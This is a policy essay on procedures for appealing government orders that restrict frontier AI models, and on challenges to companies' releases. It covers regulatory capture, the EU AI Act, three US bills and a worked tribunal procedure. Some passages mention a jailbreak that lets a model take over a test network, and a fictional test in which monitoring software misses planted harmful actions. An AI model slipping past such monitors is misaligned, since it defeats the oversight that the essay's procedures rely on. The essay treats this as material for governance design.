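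Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *A Bias Towards Business?*, by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business comments influenced the final rules. Businesses also had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a much larger study of financial regulation by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, analysed over 260,000 comments and identified more than 6,000 organisations that had lobbied. It found that wealthier organisations took part more often and had more success in changing the rules.

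In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley concludes that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than lawyers assume and can make it worse. This is a serious objection to copying every protection in administrative law. It is weaker against a short statement of reasons than against a long comment process, because a short statement takes an outside group little effort to read.

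Other studies suggest that companies do not always win. Susan Webb Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies change rules in response to coalitions of diverse organisations, and Rachel Potter's finding that agencies use their control over procedure to protect themselves from outside pressure.

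The Yackees studied business influence on rules that attracted little public attention, whereas a decision about a famous AI model would make headlines. Companies may have much more influence over the dull technical choices that precede such a decision, such as how long a test lasts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the federal framework before most people knew what it contained.

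### The one-sided appeal

An appeal that only developers can bring pushes officials towards clearing models, and a made-up example shows how far this might change their decisions. Suppose wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs society 900 units and wrongly blocking a safe one costs 100. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, officials who count only these costs should block it when

900*p* > 100(1 − *p*)

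They should therefore block any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose each block leads to an appeal, and the officials count the resulting work and embarrassment as a loss of 100 units. Adding 100 to the right-hand side raises the threshold to 20%.

| Pressure on the officials | They block a model if its risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| No appeals | 10% |
| Developers appeal every block | 20% |
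| Developers appeal every block and opponents appeal every clearance | 10% |
| Only developers appeal, but officials lose a further 1,000 units if a model they cleared proves dangerous | 10% |

With a one-sided appeal, officials clear models whose risk is between 10% and 20%, and no reviewer sees those decisions. The last row shows that fear of blame can cancel out fear of an appeal. With even more blame, officials would become too cautious.

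US chemical regulators, for example, became more lenient after losing in court. In 1989, after ten years of preparation, the EPA banned most asbestos products. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. The EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical until 2019, three years after Congress rewrote the law. The old law's demanding standard probably explains much of this delay, but the ruling also showed officials how risky it was to attempt a ban.

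In 2011, the law professor Jonathan Masur argued that the US Patent Office would grant doubtful patents to avoid reversals, because inventors could appeal a refusal but nobody could directly appeal a decision to grant a patent. Since 2012, outsiders have had much broader rights to challenge patents at the office after it grants them.

Drug regulation is evidence that unequal access to appeals need not make a regulator too permissive. A company can contest the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to approve a drug, while patients who fear the drug have little chance of contesting an approval, yet economists have complained for decades that the agency is too cautious. A common explanation is that people can identify the victims of a bad drug, but not the patients who died waiting for a good one. The agency became more willing to speed up approvals in the late 1980s, when AIDS patients organised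 and protested outside its headquarters.

Officials who clear AI models may fear blame less than drug regulators do, because it is usually harder to trace a cyberattack to a model than an injury to a drug. Fear of blame would probably still make them careful about a model that could help start a pandemic. It would do less to prevent many smaller cyberattacks, so a one-sided appeal would do the most damage there.

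Letting both sides appeal does not guarantee a balance either. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examines court challenges to the same 90 air pollution rules. Judges reviewed only 8% of them. Public-interest groups won almost all the cases they brought, but the EPA ignored or limited the effect of most of these rulings and failed to replace most of the rules that judges had struck down. An appeal against clearing a model therefore needs a reviewer who can set a deadline for a new decision and suspend the clearance if officials miss it.

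### Recording who talks to officials

Contact logs cost little to keep, and researchers have already used them to expose some influence. Wagner and colleagues could count the EPA's early contacts only because the agency had recorded them, although the law did not require it to. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office had reviewed. A rule was more likely to change when only businesses lobbied the office, but not when only public-interest groups did. The researchers used a database of the office's meetings with outsiders, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*.

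The logs revealed this pattern but did not prevent it, and they omit a lot of lobbying. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) explains that US disclosure law lets many powerful advocates avoid reporting their lobbying by describing it as legal work. A log for AI decisions should cover lawyers and investors, and officials should publish it within days. In June, such a log would have shown whether Amazon's chief executive had called before the order, a question the head of export controls refused to answer.

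Political contacts are harder to record because presidents are entitled to supervise their officials. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit did not require the EPA to record a meeting with President Carter about a pollution rule. Courts are stricter when an agency holds a formal hearing on a particular case. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately pressed the committee to allow logging in the habitat of a threatened owl. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban on private contacts in formal hearings covered the president and his staff. Congress could give appeals about AI models similar protection by requiring formal hearings for them.

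### Giving the public a representative

A public advocate is a lawyer or office that the government pays to represent people who cannot easily represent themselves. Many US states have one for electricity customers. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements negotiated by Florida's advocate produced most of the state's electricity rate reductions over about 25 years. Electricity customers mostly agree that they want lower bills, but members of the public disagree about AI models, since some fear an attack and others need the model for their work. An AI advocate should therefore argue in each case for whichever side has no competent representation. The advocate would need engineers, secure access to the evidence, and a budget that officials could not cut after losing a case.

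In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed letting a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and sue the company as the regulator can. Because the company might win over the group as well as the regulator, other groups could compete to replace it. This is a good answer to industry capture, but secrecy makes it hard to apply fully to frontier models. Few groups have the expertise, and some depend on donors with a stake in an AI company. A regulator could still give a few qualified groups most of these rights if they disclosed their funding.

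Nuclear licensing shows that outside groups can change a decision. In January 1984, a licensing board refused to authorise an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois after local groups questioned its quality control. The board approved the plant that October, after more inspections and hearings. Such refusals were extremely rare and the delay was expensive, but the groups had forced the owner to show that the work was sound.

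Unequal resources remain a problem even when everyone has the same rights. Wagner suggests having courts defer less to agencies when participation has been unbalanced, and requiring participants to filter the information they submit. For an AI appeal, a simple filter would be a 20-page limit on each side's argument, with an index to the test logs.

Amodei offers a newer remedy, which is to give anyone facing adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case. This could help a start-up search thousands of documents without hiring a large law firm. It would not help a citizens' group facing a developer that can use its own unreleased models, so the right should extend to both sides of an appeal. Page limits would become even more important, because AI makes long submissions very easy to write.

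### Keeping reviewers independent

The best evidence for Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where companies normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the study, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others check some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment tested these changes together, so random assignment alone may not produce the same result.

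Research on people who move between agencies and industry is more mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending its targets had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to display their skill. A long ban on taking industry jobs after leaving an agency would discourage the few engineers who understand frontier models from joining one. A more practical rule would make reviewers sell their shares in AI companies and keep them off cases involving a recent or prospective employer.

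Appointments matter most for political capture. In 2015, appeal judges asked a lawyer for the Patent Office whether the office changed the membership of its review panels "to get the result you want", and the lawyer said yes. An AI tribunal should choose the panel for each case by lot and forbid anyone to add members later. Staggered fixed terms would also make it harder for one president to choose the whole tribunal, as long as the president could not dismiss members at will.

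A testing body outside the government would be less exposed to pressure from the president but more exposed to pressure from the companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent testing body modelled partly on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and choose some of its governors. If AI developers had the same role, the body would need outside members, and its decisions would need to be open to appeal to a public authority, as FINRA's are to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

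### Appeals that delay a competitor

A company can profit from an appeal it expects to lose, because the appeal postpones the cost of compliance. Wagner and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation about workplace safety standards, which court challenges delayed by two years on average. By that calculation, a trade association could pay its lawyers up to $640 an hour and the delay would still save its members money.

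Companies also use objections to keep rivals off the market. Between 2006 and 2012, the drug company ViroPharma made 43 filings with the Food and Drug Administration and brought three lawsuits while generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin awaited approval, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The agency eventually rejected ViroPharma's petition and, on the same day, approved three generics. The commission sued ViroPharma's owner in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the filings and lawsuits had stopped and did not appear about to resume.

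An AI company could similarly challenge each of a competitor's releases as unsafe, and a two-month delay might last most of the time until the competitor's next model. But competitors should keep the right to object, since they may be the only outsiders able to find a serious flaw. Amazon, which reportedly alerted the government to the Fable 5 jailbreak, was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, but also sold its own AI models. These interests do not show whether its warning was right.

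In 2007 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition, unless the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency now has 150 days to answer such petitions. An AI tribunal would need to work much faster. It could let a release go ahead unless the challenger produced a test result that other engineers could repeat, and give itself three days to decide whether the result justified a pause. Challengers would have to disclose who was funding the case, and pay the developer's costs if they had knowingly submitted false evidence.

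## Appeal rights in the EU AI Act and US bills, and a full procedure worked through

EU law already entitles AI developers to reasons and a hearing, and members of the US Congress have proposed similar rights. The law and the proposals do much less for people who fear that a model is dangerous.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a danger that could spread widely through the EU. These companies must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release the models.

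### Contesting a classification in Europe

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

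The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's abilities and how many businesses use it. The developer can ask the Commission to reassess the designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. OpenAI released its last three major models within five months, so a developer might replace its model twice before it can ask. A developer that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reason to offer and would have to go to court.

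### Complaints and expert alerts

Article 89 lets "downstream providers", companies that build a model into their own AI systems, complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. A European company like Legion LegalTech would qualify, but a hospital that only uses a chatbot would not. Because the complaint must be about the developer's conduct, a company that lost a model because the Commission restricted it can't use Article 89 to challenge the restriction. The Act sets no deadline for answering complaints and provides no appeal if the Commission does nothing. The complainant could go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but can only make recommendations.

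Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission can then demand documents or test the model, but does not have to. This is the closest the Act comes to an outside challenge to a release, since the experts do not have to show that the model has harmed them. Members of the public cannot make the panel send an alert.

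### Orders to restrict or recall a model

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before demanding safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must have tested the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article does not set this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would still have to choose a milder measure if one would work as well, because EU law generally requires official action to be proportionate.

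The Commission's AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's promises binding and close the case. Anthropic also made promises to get the June restrictions lifted, but the public learned of them from a leaked letter. A Commission decision would have to state its legal basis and reasons.

Such a deal can still harm someone who had no part in it. In 2016 the Commission accepted a promise from the film studio Paramount to stop enforcing contract terms that restricted broadcasters to their own countries. The French broadcaster Canal+ had paid for exclusive rights under those terms. In *Groupe Canal+ v Commission* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to accept the promise because the Commission had not adequately protected Canal+'s contractual rights. A company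 that loses access to a model because of promises the developer made to a regulator could try the same argument.

### Reasons, hearings and fines

Article 94 gives AI developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on product safety checks. Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how and by when it can challenge it. Before acting, they must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases they can act immediately, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

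Under these rules, the Commission could have restricted Fable 5 within an afternoon, but it could not have sent a letter as bare as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's. The later review is weaker than it sounds, because the authority that imposed the restriction also conducts the review, and the regulation does not define "promptly".

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the developer reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In other cases, including recalls, the EU courts can normally only annul an unlawful decision, not replace it with their own.

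A developer has two months to sue, and the order stays in force unless a judge suspends it. EU judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens a company's survival, so a large developer would have trouble getting a suspension.

### Who cannot appeal in Europe

People other than the developer can normally challenge a decision only if they show that it affects them directly and individually. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), the Court of Justice rejected a challenge by a German importer of clementines because anyone could go into the same business. In 1998 it rejected a challenge by Greenpeace and residents of the Canary Islands to EU funding for two power stations there, because the decision affected them in the same way as everyone else in the area. Someone who fears a cyberattack would fail for the same reason. There would usually be no decision to challenge anyway,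 because the Commission does not approve models before release.

EU environmental law offers a better example. Qualifying environmental groups, and groups of at least 4,000 people from at least five member states, can ask an EU institution to review its decision. The institution must reply with reasons, and the applicants can challenge the reply in court. Legislators could give people the same right when the Commission rejects a complaint about a dangerous model.

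Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and impose fines. No order to restrict or recall a model seems to have become public by early December. The AI Office may still have acted, because it can request documents and hold a dialogue in private.

The unpublished US framework could make these powers harder to use. Conner asks whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer could face a European fine for refusing to let the AI Office test its model.

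### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that three bills before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains the most detailed procedure available. For the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the table's entries on reasons and appeals give the minimum under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress could raise or lower that minimum.

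| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
| Who tests | Licensed outside verifiers | Outside verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Standard | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Approval required before release | Federal safety standards, with a power to block unacceptably dangerous models |
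| Notice | Before an order, unless the danger is too urgent | The developer knows a decision is coming because it needs approval | Sponsors promise "due process" |
| Reasons | With every order and every decision to lift one | At least a brief explanation of a refusal | At least enough for a court to review a block |
| Deadline | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless renewed | No release until approval | Emergency powers start almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
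| Appeal | Commerce Department hearing, then court after a final order | Court | Court |
| Can outsiders challenge an approval? | There is no approval to challenge | Only if they have standing | Only if they have standing, but developers are liable for some harm to third parties |

None of these bills was law in early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger in its announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

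Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July text, the revision would not override stronger state laws.

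By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### How the FRONTIER Act would have applied in June

The July text would have given Anthropic much more than it got in June. The secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If officials had no time to warn the developer first, they would have to explain why in writing.

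The developer could then ask for a hearing within ten days. It would see all the information the secretary relied on, and the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. But a hearing officer chosen by the secretary could run the hearing, and the secretary would make the final decision. The text has no exception for classified evidence at this stage, so the secretary would have to share such evidence with the developer or not rely on it.

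Anthropic would still have struggled to get a ruling in time. The secretary has 30 days to decide after a developer asks for a hearing. If Anthropic had asked on June 13, the decision could have come as late as July 13, almost two weeks after the government lifted the restrictions.

A court might never have heard the case either. Under the July text, nobody can challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary issues a final one, unless they argue that the law itself or the secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. A developer that thought officials were punishing it for its views would probably have to wait for the final order. If the secretary withdrew the provisional order after 18 days, there would be no final order to challenge.

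The bill partly guards against officials using other laws to avoid this procedure. It would make the procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so it might let a developer sue even over an informal request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

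But whether the rule applies depends on the reason officials give. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. Even if the bill had been law, he could have sent the same letter and argued that he was not acting against a catastrophic risk. The bill defines that term by much the same scale of harm as California's law does. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the procedure to every order that takes a model off the market, whatever the stated reason.

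The July text does little for people who want a model restricted. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary only has to consider the referral, and doesn't have to explain a decision to do nothing. But if the secretary issues an order and later lifts it, the department must publish the reasons, with secrets redacted. This rule would have helped people who wanted to know in June why officials thought Fable 5 was safe again.

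### A procedure in seven steps

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of existing laws and court rulings. It assumes that Congress has created an independent tribunal by law, with panels of one lawyer and two engineers hearing its cases. It also assumes that the regulator has published a standard under which it can restrict a model that takes over a test network in more than 10% of attempts and clearly outperforms models already available to the public.

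| Step | Precedent | Main cost | Objection it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary order, for at most ten days | Emergency orders for pilots and railways | Users lose the model, perhaps because of a mistake | Nobody compensates them |
| 2. Short reasons, served with the order | Article 18 of the EU regulation | A few hours of officials' time | Officials may have decided first and looked for reasons afterwards |
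| 3. Secure disclosure of the evidence | *Ralls* and *AF (No 3)* | Secure facilities and a small risk of leaks | The public cannot check secret evidence |
| 4. Technical reply within 72 hours | George Eldridge's written reply and *Hesai* | A lost weekend for the developer's engineers | A start-up may be unable to reply so quickly |
| 5. Decision by an independent panel within seven days | The NTSB and nuclear licensing boards | Permanent staff who may often have little to do | Many of the best engineers have worked for developers |
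| 6. Full reasons within ten days | *State Farm* and Article 296 of the EU treaty | Several days of drafting | Careful reasons can still support a wrong prediction |
| 7. Court review, with the power to suspend a decision | *Freedman* and section 705 of the Administrative Procedure Act | Legal fees and weeks or months of uncertainty | Judges cannot tell whether a model is safe |

Roughly, the panel decides appeals on technical grounds and the court steps in only to keep the process fair. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, a discussion of an earlier licensing proposal, suggested a similar division for licence appeals.

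Panel review is the most expensive step. Suppose the tribunal employs 25 people at an average cost of $400,000 each. It would cost $10 million a year, or $1 million per case if it heard ten cases a year. Wrongly withdrawing a major model would cost far more, but Congress would have to fund the tribunal even in years when nothing went wrong.

Congress may also want to save money on the regulator. The LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill for this. OpenAI's proposal for federal testing has a related weakness, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could release its model if the government missed the testing deadline, so enforcing the requirement would depend on the testing agency having enough staff. A tribunal that cannot finish its tests within a week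 would have the same problem.

### The June restrictions under this procedure

The dates in the next table are real, but the events after the first letter are invented. The example assumes that officials had some evidence that attackers might use the Fable 5 jailbreak over the weekend. Without such evidence, officials should have heard Anthropic's side first.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick orders Anthropic to suspend public access to Fable 5. A page of reasons describes the jailbreak, the test result and the conditions for lifting the order. Vetted organisations may keep using Mythos 5. |
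| 6:51 p.m. | Anthropic finishes shutting off public access and tells customers why. |
| 9:21 p.m. | Two Anthropic engineers receive the full account of the jailbreak, the test logs and a summary of any secret intelligence. |
| Saturday, 5:21 p.m. | A member of the tribunal reads a short statement from each side and decides whether the danger is too urgent to wait for the panel. If not, the order stops until the panel decides. |
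| Monday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic submits its technical reply, arguing that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws. |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | Engineers from both sides run the same test on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 while the panel's engineers watch. |
| Thursday | The panel questions both sides at a closed hearing. |
| Friday, June 19 | The panel lifts, changes or confirms the order. |
| Monday, June 22, 5:21 p.m. | The panel has published its full reasons. Without its decision, the temporary order would have expired by now. |

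The panel should order at least 200 attempts per model. Suppose Fable 5 succeeds in 35% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in 32.5%. With 40 attempts each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 18 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 23 points in Fable 5's, so the panel could not tell whether the models were similar or very different. With 200 attempts each, the interval would shrink to between about 7 points in GPT-5.5's favour and 12 in Fable 5's. Running 200 is practical because engineers can run many attempts at the same time.

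With that result, the panel would lift the order, since Fable 5 does not clearly outperform a model that is already public. Customers would get Fable 5 back on June 19 instead of July 1. If each day without it cost Anthropic and its users $4 million, they would save $48 million.

But both models would have taken over the test network in about a third of attempts. Someone could reasonably object that the standard allows one dangerous model because another is about as dangerous. The panel can't rewrite the standard, but it should point out this problem in its reasons. The regulator could then change the standard or open a case against both models.

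Now suppose that GPT-5.5 succeeds in only 5 of its 200 attempts, or 2.5%. The difference is 32.5 points, with an interval from about 26 to 39, and the panel would confirm the restriction. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak and ask for another test, and the government would have to lift the restriction if the model passed. Officials couldn't also demand that Anthropic coordinate with them on future models, because the order didn't include that condition.

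If Anthropic still disagreed, it could ask a court to suspend the panel's decision. The new law would give officials a clear power to restrict hosted models, so the judge would not have to decide whether using a chatbot counts as an export.

Under this procedure, Anthropic's customers would still have lost Fable 5 for a week, even if officials were wrong. Congress could compensate them, but officials who feared large payouts might then hesitate to stop a dangerous model. The procedure also could not make officials honest, only make it more likely that someone else would notice a weak case within days.

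### A company's disputed release

The same seven steps can apply to a company's decision to release a model, except that the law could require the company to publish its reasons two weeks before the release. This is feasible because the company can give notice before anyone is in danger.

In this fictional example, a company announces on day 1 that it will offer a new model, Model L, on day 15. The company says that the model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor and that monitoring software will catch most of the remaining problems. The regulator has no objection.

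The law has to specify who can challenge the release. In this example, a licensed verifier, a state attorney general, the public advocate, or five members of the company's safety staff acting together can do so. Anyone else can send them evidence. State attorneys general already have a role in the American proposals. A June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have let them ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that sharing enforcement with the states would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

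On day 4, a verifier files a challenge. The verifier had planted 200 harmful actions in the model's work, and the company's monitors missed 60 of them, or 30% (confidence interval about 24% to 37%). The company had not published a miss rate or explained how many misses it would accept.

By day 7, the tribunal's engineers have repeated part of the test and accepted the case. If they had been unable to repeat the result, they would have dismissed the challenge and the release would have gone ahead on schedule. The company must now give the verifier secure access to its monitoring results, as officials had to do for Anthropic in June. On day 10, the company replies that the planted actions were unusually subtle and that other safeguards would stop most of them.

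The panel holds a hearing on day 12 and decides on day 13. It finds that the other safeguards depend partly on the same monitors, so the company may have counted the same protection twice. The panel sends the decision back without declaring Model L unsafe. It asks how many harmful actions would get past all the safeguards together, and what number would have stopped the release.

The panel also issues a temporary order delaying the release for up to ten days. The company runs the test and finds that 12% of the harmful actions get past every safeguard. Its own experts think anything above 5% is too risky. It decides to release Model L on day 20 without the ability to work unsupervised for long periods, and publishes its reasons. The challenge has delayed the release by five days.

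A company could answer both questions and still release the model unchanged. Because the company can still withdraw a hosted model, the panel should allow its release unless the regulator shows that the model breaks the published standard. The company would remain fully responsible for the decision, and anyone who later sued would have access to its answers. For published weights, the panel should be able to continue the delay until the company shows that the model meets the standard.

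Most releases would not be delayed beyond the two-week notice period, because a panel can usually dismiss a weak challenge or decide a strong one in that time. The notice period would still hold up a company that is ready to launch on day 1, and competitors would learn what is coming. OpenAI, for example, explained its reasons for releasing GPT-6 Astra only two days before the launch. Under this procedure, it would have had to publish them in August or wait until mid-September to launch.

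The court step works worst in this case. The company can sue if the panel delays the model, because it is losing money, but the verifier usually can't sue if the panel clears it, because the verifier has suffered no injury of its own. Congress could instead let challengers appeal to a larger panel of the same tribunal. Both sides would then get a second hearing, but only the company would be likely to get a hearing before a judge.

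The company might also argue that delaying a release restricts its speech. A judge who agreed could strike down the procedure for releases while leaving the rest in place.

Internal use is harder to challenge, because people outside the company will not know about it. The FRONTIER Act's July text and the SAFE AI Act both cover internal use, but in practice only safety staff, verifiers or government evaluators could bring a challenge. The company could give them two weeks' confidential notice, and the tribunal could hear the challenge in private and publish a summary once the danger had passed.
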